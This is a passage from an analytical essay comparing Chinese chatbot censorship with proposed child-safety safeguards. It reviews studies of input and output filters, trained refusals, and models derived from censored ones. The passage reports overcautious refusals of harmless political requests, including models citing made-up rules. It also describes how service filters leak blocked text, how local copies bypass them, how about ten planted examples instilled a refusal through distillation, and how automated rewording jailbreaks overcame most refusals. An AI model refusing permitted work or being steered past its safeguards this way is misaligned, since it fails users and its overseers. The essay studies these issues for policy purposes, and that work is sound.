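If the safeguard fails once in a million conversations, a company should expect about ten failures over ten million conversations, and its chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000.

Testing can't guarantee that a safeguard will work either. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million test conversations with no failures. Those tests also have to resemble real use, and a user trying to get round the safeguard will look for cases the tests missed.

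This is a good argument against a law that demands perfection, as AB 1064's wording nearly did, but not against one that requires a low failure rate or reasonable measures. If a restriction had to be perfect to count as feasible, Chinese censorship wouldn't count either. China's regulator requires only a pass mark, and jailbreaks often succeeded in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

### Where the two sides part

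Some of the dispute is about law or values, such as how much privacy a child's safety is worth. The rest comes down to questions that evidence could answer:

- How often do safeguards fail, both in ordinary use over months and when a teenager tries to get past them? CCIA is right that some users will succeed, but its argument is much weaker if that means one in a million than if it means one in four.
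- Do clinicians and other trained judges agree on which replies encourage self-harm or flatter a child excessively? If they mostly do, developers have something to build to. If they don't, redrafting the law may not help much.
- How many useful replies does a company lose when it makes a safeguard strict enough to stop most harmful ones? The coalition's sick-parent example could be one item in such a test.
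- Can a chatbot recognise an eating disorder or growing dependence that the user never mentions, and how often would it wrongly suspect one?
- How many teenagers do age checks miss, and how many adults do they wrongly treat as children, when nobody has to show an ID?
- When a strict rule arrives, do companies build a narrower safeguard or withdraw the product? SB 1119's main duties begin in July 2027, so California should soon have evidence of its own.

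## Whether the censorship sits in the model or in the service around it

Chinese companies use post-training and service-level filters together. Baidu described such a mixture in a white paper in August 2023, nine days after the Interim Measures took effect. *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) reports that Baidu combined cleaned training data, controls on the words in users' questions, and management of the output.

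How much of the censorship sits in the model rather than the service around it matters for the argument about protective rules. If a company censored only with filters, that would show that it can police its own website, but not that anyone can build a narrow restriction into a model. Those filters also wouldn't protect a child who uses another company's app built on a downloaded copy of the model.

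### One question on its way through a chat service

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues observed the checks in operation in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a study presented at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2026. In March 2025 they put 80 sensitive questions to five services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. They asked each question five times in each of English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, using a new chat every time and leaving web search available. They also decrypted the traffic between their own browser and the service to compare what the server sent with what appeared on the screen.

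One of their questions was "Who is the leader of China?", which nobody would call subversive. It still ran into trouble at several points.

The service first scans the question. Kimi blocked this one at that stage when it was written in simplified characters but let it through in traditional ones. An input check works well when the user names a forbidden subject. Four of the five services blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" at this stage, along with "What does 'May 35th' mean?", a coded way of writing 4 June. The check also takes little compute, since the model never writes anything. But it can't catch an innocent question whose answer is forbidden.

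If the question passes, the service decides whether to search the web. Baidu-Chat sometimes stopped just before searching, and Baidu-Chat, Kimi and DeepSeek sometimes stopped after the results came in. A check at this stage can catch a harmless-looking question that leads to banned pages, but not anything the model learned in training. It also has nothing to check when the service skips the search, as DeepSeek did about 84% of the time.

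Web search also brings in material that developers are supposed to keep out. Ito and Takaguchi note that China's safety standard for generative AI doesn't allow Wikipedia in the training data. But Wikipedia appeared in Qwen's search results 373 times in the tests, and Qwen answered in 339 of those cases.

Next the model writes its reply, the only stage at which the restriction is part of the model. Post-training may lead it to refuse or give the official account, even when the question is worded in a way that no list of banned words anticipated. But the model's output is partly random, so it may refuse a question once and answer it the next time.

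Another check scans the reply as the model generates it. This check was the main obstacle for the question about China's leader, because a correct answer contains the name Xi Jinping. DeepSeek's output check blocked the reply in at least four of the five runs in each language. An output check can catch forbidden text however the user phrased the question, but only after the model has produced it.

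A user may read a reply before the service deletes it, because chat services send replies in pieces while the model is still writing so that people don't have to wait. In one test, Qwen's server sent a complete answer that named Xi and described his position, while the page showed only a warning about "inappropriate content". On Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, a blocked reply was sometimes visible for a moment before the page removed it, which gave users a chance to read it or take a screenshot.

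### What the network traffic showed

All five services blocked some questions at the input and some replies at the output, but relied on each stage to very different degrees. The table counts each question once per language, for a total of 240 per service.

| Service | Questions blocked at least once, of 240 | Stage with the most blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | Output (79% of blocks) |
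| Kimi | 117 | Output (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 88 | Output (62%) |
| Qwen | 62 | Input (74%) |
| Doubao | 14 | Input (89%) |

The figures exclude replies in which the model itself refused or gave the official line, so Doubao's figure of 14 doesn't mean the service is uncensored.

When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question at the input, it did so in all five runs. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same questions in both Chinese scripts but a largely different set in English, as one would expect if someone had written a separate word list for each language.

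The output checks look much worse. Across the services, they blocked 349 questions at least once, but only 29 of those in all five runs. The comparison is partly unfair, because an output check responds to what the model wrote, and if the model left out the sensitive part in a run, there was nothing to block.

The checks also let much of the blocked material reach users' devices. The replies that DeepSeek and Qwen cut off were on average nearly as long as complete ones, so almost all of the text had already arrived. Baidu-Chat sent the complete reply but had the browser display only part of it, occasionally just a word or two. When a service blocked a question after searching, it had already sent the links. Kimi sent an average of 27 links per question, some to sites blocked on the mainland by the Great Firewall, China's national internet filter.

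Users would often struggle to tell whether the model or the service around it was responsible. When DeepSeek blocked a question at the input, the page showed no warning and displayed what looked like an ordinary refusal by the model. Ablove and colleagues needed the network traffic to distinguish these blocks from the model's own refusals. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) makes the broader point that outsiders can't tell a closed model's trained behaviour from the effects of a filter.

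The companies have changed their services since March 2025, but they still use external checks. When Qwen's server blocked a message in that study, it returned the error code "data inspection failed", and Liu and colleagues got the same code when they tested a much newer Qwen model for their 2026 paper. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with propaganda campaigns, also attributes some of the blocking it recorded to the provider rather than the model.

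### Why companies don't rely on training alone

Ablove and colleagues think trained refusal is too unreliable to satisfy a strict law, partly because a model's replies vary randomly and jailbreaks work. They also found refusals to be inconsistent in their own tests. Some replies were stock refusals written by the model itself, such as DeepSeek's "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." No question that drew one of these refusals did so every time, and on average the model refused in three runs out of five.

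The propaganda trained into the model was unreliable too. The researchers asked Qwen five times why Qin Gang, China's former foreign minister, had been dismissed. One answer was that he hadn't been, and that the change was a normal rotation of officials. The other four mentioned reports of an extramarital affair.

A refusal rate of three in five is well short of the legal standard. According to Ito and Takaguchi, the government's technical requirements call for a test on at least 300 questions that ought to be refused, with a refusal rate of at least 95%. The comparison is rough because the researchers didn't use the regulator's questions.

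Layers can close the gap. Suppose, with invented figures, that post-training makes a model refuse 60% of forbidden questions and that an output check stops 90% of the forbidden answers that remain. The service then stops

1 − (0.4 × 0.1) = 96%,

which is just over the pass mark, although either layer would fail by itself. In practice the gain is smaller if the questions that get past the model also tend to get past the check.

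The study is much better evidence about the filters than about training. It treats trained refusal as outside its scope and calls its observations about it anecdotal. The models also date from early 2025, and a developer may since have trained one that refuses far more consistently. The study does establish that five large companies, all with a strong incentive to get censorship right, chose to add external checks.

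Trained avoidance has one advantage for a censor: it is harder to notice, as the authors also point out. Users can see when a message has been blocked, but a smooth and slightly false answer looks like any other answer.

### What remains when the service is gone

Running a downloaded model on a personal computer bypasses the company's checks, so any remaining restriction must be in the weights. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, studied DeepSeek's R1 for this reason. R1 avoided political questions on DeepSeek's website, as other Chinese chatbots did on theirs, but it also avoided them when run privately.

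The researchers separate two kinds of restriction. *Global censorship* is refusal that R1 shares with other companies' models, such as declining to explain how to make explosives. *Local censorship* is R1's avoidance of a question that the other models answer. When the researchers gave o3-mini-high, an American model from OpenAI, an existing set of 1,156 prompts about subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, it refused about 83% of them, largely because they asked for something harmful. Without the distinction, anyone counting R1's refusals on that set would have mistaken many ordinary safety refusals for political censorship.

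So they built a new set of questions. They took subjects from China Digital Times, a news organisation that archives articles censors have deleted from the Chinese internet, and gathered questions about those subjects from Reddit, Twitter and an OpenAI model. They removed every question that any of three American models treated as unsafe, then kept the roughly 10,030 remaining questions that R1 censored.

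R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped this step in the censored replies. Of these replies, 97.3% were stock answers favourable to China. For example, when asked for the historical background to Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that Taiwan had been part of China "since ancient times". The other 2.7% were open refusals, so a tester who counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship.

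DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored about 13% of the same questions when the researchers ran it through Microsoft's cloud. V3 was bound to score lower because the researchers had chosen the questions for their effect on R1, but the difference is large enough to suggest that much of the censorship came from R1's post-training and not from the text both models were trained on.

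R1's restriction wasn't robust, since a simple jailbreak got past most of it. But the study shows that a developer can put a political restriction into the weights of a highly capable model, which supports the existence proof better than blocked messages on a website do.

### Reasoning that disappears from the answer

Because R1 displays its reasoning, researchers can also look for material that appears there but not in the final answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from the China Digital Times archive. They used DeepSeek's official API, which lets other companies' software send requests to its models.

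The service blocked few topics outright. Four produced the error message "Content Exists Risk" and eight produced an empty reply. For another 72 topics, about 11% of the total, words from the topic appeared in the reasoning but none appeared in the final answer. Neither blocking nor this omission occurred with 20 comparison topics unrelated to Chinese politics, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal.

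The researchers then gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, had it write an answer, and looked for words that V3 used and R1 did not. "Transparency" was missing from R1's answers on 52 topics about particular events, and "government" was missing from its answers on 66 broader topics. This is suggestive, but V3 is a different model and might have written a different answer anyway. The keyword test is also crude, because an answer can discuss a protest without repeating the words of the question.

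The audit is weak evidence about whether the censorship is in the model or the service. The request went through DeepSeek's own service, which could in principle have altered the answer after the model had finished reasoning. The results also differ from those in R1dacted. Naseh and colleagues found that R1's censored replies usually had no reasoning, whereas Qiu and colleagues found relevant reasoning behind every reply that wasn't empty. Different wording or different ways of accessing the model may explain this. Naseh and colleagues may also have overlooked censored replies that included reasoning, since they mostly identified censorship by the missing reasoning.

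### What copies and descendants inherit

A filter stays with the provider, so only trained behaviour can spread to copies of a model. Liu and colleagues couldn't distinguish filtering from trained behaviour in their experiments, but the greater tendency to refuse requests about China also appeared in open-weight models.

A developer who downloads an open-weight model may not notice its political bias. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. In Chinese, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party talking points that CAISI checked for, compared with 7% in English. These figures don't separate the effect of the weights from that of any filter, but they suggest that a developer who tests a copy only in English could miss most of the bias.

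Many developers train the copy further before they use it, which makes the outcome hard to predict. Ito and Takaguchi found at least 19 open models that Japanese companies had built on Chinese ones by July 2025. Japanese government projects had registered some of them as "domestic base models". The researchers put 300 Chinese-language questions about state power, national security and separatism to four of these models, all based on Alibaba's Qwen, and searched the replies for phrases such as "I cannot answer" or "As an AI language model". Two models never used such a phrase, and the other two used one in 11% and 35.7% of their replies.

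By the standard of R1dacted, some of the refusals in the 11% are global and have nothing to do with China. Many of the questions asked for help with something dubious, such as spreading false information to win support for Uyghur independence, and Meta's Llama 2 13B, an American model, scored 21.3% on the same test. The inherited censorship shows in the content of the replies. One of the Japanese models answered a question about Taiwan by citing the constitution of the People's Republic and calling the island an inseparable part of China.

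Nobody knows why two of the models lost the restriction and two kept it. As far as Ito and Takaguchi could find out, all four had gone through much the same further training on Japanese text. *Guided Intelligence*, a report on the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's website, is more pessimistic. It found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official line. Four models are too few to settle how hard the restriction is to remove.

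Developers can also train a model, usually a smaller one, on another model's answers, which is called *distillation*. A restriction that rarely appears in those answers may not carry over to the new model. DeepSeek made six smaller models this way from about 800,000 examples. On the 10,030 questions that R1 had censored, Naseh and colleagues found censorship in only 0.15% to 0.30% of these models' replies.

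That could mean that distillation passes on restrictions poorly, or only that DeepSeek's examples contained little politics. To test this, the researchers distilled a model themselves, training a small Qwen model on a set of 1,000 examples to which they had added a few censored replies about Taiwan. With 30 such replies, the model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan (95.5%), and its mathematics and science scores barely fell. With only 10, the rate was 82%, rising to 98.5% when those 10 were identical open refusals.

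Ten examples were enough to make a model refuse a topic almost every time, which is evidence against the claim that a targeted restriction must take a lot of work. But as the researchers added more Taiwan examples, the model also censored more questions on other Chinese subjects and began to skip its reasoning on some ordinary science questions. The starting model was Chinese, which may have made the refusals easier to train.

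More recent work also indicates that models derived from a censored model need not inherit its restrictions, and that the restrictions can be removed from the original model's weights. In July 2026, the San Francisco company CTGT found that a model it had distilled from DeepSeek V4 Flash did not pick up the censorship, according to Semafor. Other groups have retrained or edited R1 itself to answer political questions while keeping most of its ability.

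### Where a protective restriction would have to go

When a company runs a chatbot itself, a protective restriction doesn't have to be in the weights. The company can check the message, the reply and the earlier conversation, and it can change a filter the same day without retraining the model. Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer III both used chatbots run this way. The leaks that Ablove and colleagues found would matter little in such cases, since a teenager in distress is unlikely to decrypt network traffic.

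A censor can perhaps tolerate a forbidden sentence that appears for two seconds before it is deleted, but two seconds may be long enough to do harm if the sentence describes a method of suicide. A protective service would have to check each part of a reply before showing it, so users would wait longer for their answers. The delay would be a real drawback but not a prohibitive one, and a company could limit it to conversations that already showed signs of risk.

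When an app sends its users' messages to another company's model, the provider's checks can still apply, as the error messages from DeepSeek's API show. But the provider may see only the text the app passes on, and may not know, for example, that a user is thirteen.

A downloaded model keeps its trained behaviour but loses any filters in the service around it. Protective behaviour has some advantage over political censorship here. Naseh and colleagues class refusal to give suicide instructions as global censorship, which the major developers already train into their models. A small company that builds a companion app on an open-weight model therefore starts with some protection, wherever the model came from.

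A model may not keep its refusals when a company trains it further. The Japanese companies trained their models on ordinary Japanese text, and two of the four models lost the political refusals. A company that trains a model on romantic dialogue could remove its refusals about self-harm in the same way without noticing. If the company distils a smaller model from examples that never mention suicide, it has little reason to expect those refusals to carry over.

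So a rule that bound only the original developer would miss a large part of the problem. The company that runs the app is better placed to add its own filter, put protective examples back into the training data, and test the finished product after each round of training. Chinese law requires an app built on someone else's model to register separately, and California's companion-chatbot laws place their duties on the operator. Neither approach reaches a person who runs a model on a home computer, where there is no operator and the user can retrain the model or switch to another one.

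## How precisely the censorship hits its target

A company could satisfy a censor by refusing to discuss politics at all, which would stop nearly every forbidden answer. Only if the Chinese restrictions are reasonably precise are they a useful example for people designing safeguards that have to leave most conversations alone. Counting refusals gives only a rough idea of how precise they are.

### Sensitive and less sensitive questions

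Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, a study in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in 2026, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. They drew the questions from events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had singled out for blocking. They asked most models each question 100 times. These are the results in Chinese:

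| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 8% |
| American models | 0% to 2.8% | 6% to 10% |

An answer counted as "completely inaccurate" if it left out the key facts. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. That might be censorship, or the model might have known little about Liu and made something up. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were no less accurate than the American models, so the evidence for deliberate inaccuracy comes mainly from DeepSeek.

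Thirty of the questions were less sensitive, and the researchers checked that Baidu, a censored search engine, returned information on their subjects. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions. If the Chinese models had refused because they were less capable or overcautious in general, they should have refused these questions about as often as the more sensitive ones.

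The study can't show that Chinese law caused the refusals, because the companies whose models it compares also differ in their training text, customers and resources. ChatGLM's low refusal rate suggests the law may have mattered, since the version tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect. But ChatGLM also has academic origins, and one model isn't enough to separate the two explanations. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, narrow the possibilities a little. They tested seven open-weight models before and after post-training and traced geopolitical bias to post-training, the stage at which developers make their choices, but the finding doesn't show why developers made them.

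The models are also old. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023 and the fourth, from DeepSeek, dates from early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current products behave.

### One request, three places

Comparing one country's models with another's is unreliable, even with newer models. Liu and colleagues made this comparison using harmful requests and estimated that the Chinese models' extra strictness was 18.4 percentage points greater for political requests than for others. When they left out the two most lenient American models, the estimate fell to about zero.

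Their main experiment avoids this problem by comparing each model with itself. It has a *factorial design*, which means that the researchers varied several features of a request and tested every combination. They started with 18 policies, such as a new minimum wage, and wrote each request as coming from an ordinary citizen. They then varied three things:

- the place, which was in China, in a foreign democracy or invented
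- the task, which was either to help organise other people or to help the user write or research something alone
- the user's position, which was for or against the government's policy

That makes 12 versions of each request and 216 in all. Across the three places, only the city names and the word for the government changed, for example from Guangzhou and Wuhan to Lyon and Marseille. All the activities were lawful and nonviolent. If a model helps with a request set in Lyon but refuses the same request set in Guangzhou, the place must account for the difference, although the experiment can't show how the model came to make that distinction.

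The Chinese models' refusal rate in English was 28.5% for invented places, close to the 24.0% for foreign countries and far below the 86.1% for China. The averages conceal large differences between the models:

| Model | Refused, China | Refused, foreign country | Change when the task is organising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | +49 points |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 points |
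| Kimi | 84.7% | 11.1% | +19 points |
| Qwen | 70.8% | 12.5% | +42 points |

Doubao accounts for most of the refusals of foreign requests. The other three models refused only about one foreign request in eight or nine, so they distinguished fairly well between China and other countries. Doubao seems to refuse requests involving political activity in general, and to do so even more often when they concern China.

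Two AI reviewers scored the answers, and the gap barely changed when people scored a sample of 480. By the human count, the refusal rates were 77.3% for China and 21.6% for foreign countries.

A different kind of test gave a similar result for an older model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek's R1 with mostly Western models on 100 questions sensitive in China and 100 sensitive in the United States. R1's answers stood out only on the Chinese questions. A copy of R1 hosted by Amazon didn't stand out on either set, so copies of a model with the same name may behave differently.

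### Criticism and organising

Country is only one part of the target. Earlier research on Chinese social media, which Liu and colleagues build on, found that censors left up a good deal of harsh criticism but removed posts that could help people organise. The usual explanation is that rulers can learn from complaints what is going wrong, while organised crowds threaten them.

The Chinese models' refusals depended more on whether a request involved organising people than on whether it opposed the government. Asking for help to organise people raised their refusal rate by 27.1 percentage points, while opposing the government raised it by 15.0. They refused 23.6% of solo tasks that supported a government policy and 53.7% of requests to organise support for it. Since both kinds of request were supportive, a general tendency to refuse criticism wouldn't explain the increase.

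The researchers also tested non-political activities, such as a charity book drive for a public library. Organising raised refusals for these activities by about 8 points, but with only 12 such prompts per model, the true effect could easily be zero.

The restriction is much less precise when the user wants to criticise the government alone. The Chinese models refused 42% of these requests, which included help with an opinion piece. That figure is an average across all three kinds of place, so the rate for China was probably higher.

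Whether this counts as over-refusal depends on what the censorship is meant to block. By the standards of the old social media censors, it does. But the Interim Measures ban content that harms the nation's image, and a cautious company lawyer could decide that a critical opinion piece does so. Refusing to criticise a policy in Lyon is harder to justify on those grounds.

The researchers tested whether the excess occurs because the models can't distinguish criticism from organising. They gave the four Chinese models the same requests in Chinese and asked them only to classify each one by its potential for collective action. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled solo criticism as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time. Doubao refused to classify requests involving political organising in China 61 of 72 times, and almost never refused otherwise.

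The first three models refused 20.6% of the requests they themselves had labelled non-mobilising. DeepSeek refused the largest share, 35.1%, compared with 17.6% for Qwen and 7.9% for Kimi. The labels came from the Chinese test and the refusals from the English one, so these percentages may change when the researchers match the languages.

These models can tell the difference but refuse anyway, which suggests that the excess refusals come from how the restriction uses that ability, not from a lack of it. If the models couldn't tell the difference, their developers would need better models before they could narrow the restriction. A developer may have made the restriction broad because regulators punish a forbidden answer more than an unnecessary refusal. Ordinary safety training could also have made the model more likely to refuse anything that sounded political, without anyone choosing that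 result. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

These requests are also easier to classify than most real ones. The researchers wrote them from templates, and each states plainly whether the user wants to recruit other people. A request for help finding neighbours with the same complaint is harder to classify. A score of 95% on clear cases shows that the distinction is available to the model, but a developer might still struggle with borderline ones.

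### Answers that avoid the question

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the effect of organising stayed about the same, at 29.2 points, but the gap between requests about China and requests about foreign countries fell from about 62 points to 18. A tester might conclude that the models are much less sensitive about China when used in Chinese.

Part of that apparent improvement is deflection. In Chinese, 23% of the political answers hedged heavily or gave only part of the help without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. A test that counts only refusals scores these answers as successes, even though a user who wanted a petition may get a few paragraphs about official procedures instead. When the researchers counted these answers as failures to help, the gap in Chinese rose to 32 points. That is still only about half the English gap, so deflection doesn't explain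 the whole difference. The Chinese scores are preliminary.

A benchmark published in September 2026 by the German AI company Aleph Alpha classifies how models respond to questions. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech news report, the benchmark contains 967 hand-picked questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Taiwan and internet censorship. Six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers to between 17% and 41% of them, and otherwise repeated the official position, evaded the question or refused. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of the questions, which at least makes it clear to users that they haven't had an answer.

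Among the comparison models, the French model Mistral Small gave balanced answers to 92% of the questions and the American model Claude Sonnet 5 to 70%, so an unbalanced answer is not always a sign of Chinese censorship. Aleph Alpha has a commercial reason to make Chinese models look bad, because it sells AI to governments and companies that want an alternative to foreign suppliers. Jarvis AI also notes this, and adds that Aleph Alpha published its method and sample answers for others to check.

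*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), written for the testing company Vals AI, reports similar results. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused, but they often endorsed official positions. However, when asked whether China violates human rights, one of them, GLM-5.3 Flash, began its answer with "Yes" and pointed to extensive documentation.

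The results also changed with the setting. Chinese models generally leaned less towards Beijing when Ozerov told them they were working for a US company, or ran them inside software for coding agents. Forcing them to answer yes or no sometimes changed the results substantially, and made the models more likely to reason about what answer they were expected to give. A developer who measures precision in one setting can't assume it will be the same in another.

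A model with a low refusal rate may be heavily or lightly censored, or it may recite the official line in Chinese and criticise it in English, so a tester has to read the answers to find out which.

### Restrictions that nobody ordered

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the American models also refused requests about China more often (22.9%) than requests about other countries (none). The three companies that made these models probably did not intend to discourage petitions in China.

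The same thing happens with other governments. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 14% of the requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of those about countries that restrict it. The Board sent the requests from Australia, mostly to computers in the United States, so none of the restrictive countries' laws obviously applied.

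Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer against the King of Thailand, citing Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. Other models refused to criticise Xi Jinping, claiming a general rule against criticising named leaders, but wrote the flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles without mentioning the rule.

The Board says it can't determine the cause. A reasonable guess is that the models are protecting the user, because someone who hands out flyers in a repressive country may go to prison. When models advised against protesting such governments, they often mentioned safety and legal risks. But the Board warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable, and the made-up rules support that warning. The Board also used few prompts, and it found no significant difference in refusals when it asked the models for opinions instead of flyers and poems.

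In *Europe, we have a problem*, Mendès France (2026) asked Mistral Medium, a French company's model, about the camps in Xinjiang. It answered "no" or denied that the camps existed in 69 of 70 runs in Chinese, but in none of the ten runs in French and English. When asked in Chinese, Mistral's newer flagship, Mistral Large 4, refused to write a tribute for the anniversary of the Tiananmen killings, sometimes citing Chinese law. Mistral is unlikely to have wanted this. The models may have learned it from Chinese text or from another model's answers.

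Aleph Alpha suspects the second route for Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American chipmaker Nvidia that gave the party line in 17% of its answers. About 3,500 of the model's 9.3 million post-training examples, or roughly one in 2,700, came from DeepSeek and Qwen models. Nobody has shown that those examples were responsible.

Not every model behaves this way. *InfoOps Bench* asked 19 models for help with 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, and compared the results with harmless political claims. For ten of the models, compliance was less than 10 percentage points lower on the critical claims. Claude Opus 5 helped more often with the critical claims (83%) than with the harmless ones (70%). Its caution about harmless political claims, viewed alone, might have looked like censorship.

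These cases make the Chinese example weaker evidence that a company can build a restriction to specification, because some of what looks like a targeted restriction can appear without anyone intending it. They also mean a total refusal rate is nearly useless for detecting a deliberate restriction. In *Model Audit*, which compares models' answers to the same prompts in different languages, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the prompts and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%.

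### Side effects on other tasks

The best evidence of spillover comes from CEIAS, which asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 places. The questions ranged from food and geography to elections, protests and human rights. The AI model Claude scored each answer from 0, for staying on the subject, to 3, for barely mentioning the place and reciting something like official Chinese rhetoric.

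Excluding Taiwan, 551 of 5,760 answers (about one in ten) scored 2 or 3. On the sensitive topics, the rate was about one in three for Kimi and one in four for DeepSeek. On questions about a country's political opposition, Kimi failed 69% of the time and DeepSeek 19%. It made no difference whether the country was friendly to China. All four models gave clean answers on food, geography, history and most economic subjects.

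This result is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that Kimi and DeepSeek treated foreign requests quite differently from Chinese ones, because the two studies measured different failures. Liu and colleagues looked for refusals to help with an activity, while CEIAS looked for Chinese slogans in answers to factual questions, such as praise for "win-win cooperation" in an answer about press freedom in Estonia. The studies also used different versions of the models, and CEIAS reached them through OpenRouter, an intermediary that passes requests to various hosts, some of which may add their own instructions.

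On the ten worst topics, the share of answers with substantial Chinese messaging also depended on language, rising from 24% in English to 59% in Mandarin. GLM-5's share rose from 8% to 62%, while Qwen's stayed at roughly 14%. Evidently, four Chinese companies under the same rules can produce models with very different amounts of spillover.

Taiwan is the exception to the uncensored answers about food. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen first explained that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. Of the 160 answers about Taiwan, 81% contained substantial censorship like this. Ozerov found that some models insert official terms implying that Taiwan belongs to China into routine tasks, where a user may not notice them. OpenAI's most recent image model also used such terms.

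Some side effects are odd. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused. They suspect a nearby rock inscription praising Mao Zedong was the cause. If so, a connection that hardly any tourist would have in mind triggered the restriction.

The most worrying reported side effect is insecure code. According to CEIAS, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time. Adding a politically sensitive detail to the request, such as saying the code would be used in Tibet, raised the likelihood of severe flaws by up to 50%. If that is a relative increase, the rate rose to as much as about 28%. DeepSeek probably didn't intend this, since insecure code in Tibet wouldn't improve social stability. It is more likely that training the model against certain subjects also changed how it works when those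 subjects appear in the background, but this is a guess. R1 is also an old model now.

### The price of a narrower restriction

A more precise restriction usually misses more of what it targets, because it refuses less. Liu and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of this tradeoff, at least for telling China from other countries. Doubao refused 98.6% of the requests about China and DeepSeek 90.3%, but Doubao also refused more than five times as many requests about other countries. A censor who cared at all about foreign users would probably choose DeepSeek's version, which suggests that a developer can gain a good deal of precision with a modest loss of coverage.

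DeepSeek did much less well at separating criticism from organising, since it refused both about equally often. Qwen separated them far more clearly, but it also refused the fewest requests about China. No model in the experiment was as selective as Qwen while refusing as many requests about China as DeepSeek. There may be a trade-off between the two, or the developers may never have tried to achieve both.

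Developers have little reason to make the censorship precise. China's approval test allows a model to refuse at most 5% of harmless questions, but CEIAS thinks companies most likely write those questions themselves, so they could choose ones that are nowhere near a sensitive subject. The limit also applies only to refusals, which gives developers no reason to fix an answer about Estonia that ends in a slogan.

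A 5% limit on wrongful refusals would be far too loose for everyday use, because harmless messages vastly outnumber forbidden ones. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 messages ask for something forbidden, and that a restriction refuses 90 of them. If it also refused 1% of the harmless messages, it would turn away 999 of them, and about 11 of every 12 refusals would be mistakes. At 5%, there would be 4,995 mistakes. The developer would have to cut the error rate on harmless messages to about 0.09% for mistakes to be no more common than correct refusals.

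In practice, errors cluster around the restricted subject, so the Chinese models can do well at mathematics and cooking and still be unreliable on press freedom. An imprecise restriction therefore does almost no harm to most users. It mainly harms people with a legitimate reason to ask about a related subject, such as a student writing about the opposition in Kenya, and a general benchmark will hardly detect this harm. To measure it, a developer has to test questions on related subjects separately, in every language it serves, and read the answers as well as count the refusals.

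## How well the censorship holds under rewording and jailbreaks

When a model refuses a request, the user can reword it and try again. How often that works determines whether the Chinese example shows only that a company can impose a narrow restriction, or also that the restriction holds when a user keeps trying. Most of the evidence suggests that it doesn't hold, though the widest comparison of models didn't test the topics that the Chinese government forbids.

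### Requests for help with repression

In that comparison, Liu and colleagues gave ten models the same 144 requests in English, Chinese and French. Whenever a model refused, an automated attacker reworded the request up to 64 times without changing what it asked for. An AI judge scored each reply out of ten, and an attack succeeded only if the reply got full marks, so a partly helpful answer counted as a failed attack.

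In English, the attacks overcame 74.5% of the refusals by the four Chinese models and 40.7% of those by the four American ones. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Share of refusals overcome | English | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.3% | 17.6% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.6% | 34.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.6% | 70.7% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 67.6% | 50.7% | 38.5% |
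| Doubao | 69.4% | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.6% | 77.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o | 81.4% | 73.9% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek | 87.5% | 26.6% | 57.6% |

Non-Chinese models can have fragile refusals too. OpenAI's GPT-4o dropped its refusals more often in English than three of the four Chinese models, and in Chinese it did so more often than any other model. Across the ten models, how often a model refused plain requests was essentially unrelated to how well its refusals held up. Only Claude and Gemini both refused plain requests often and had refusals that held up well.

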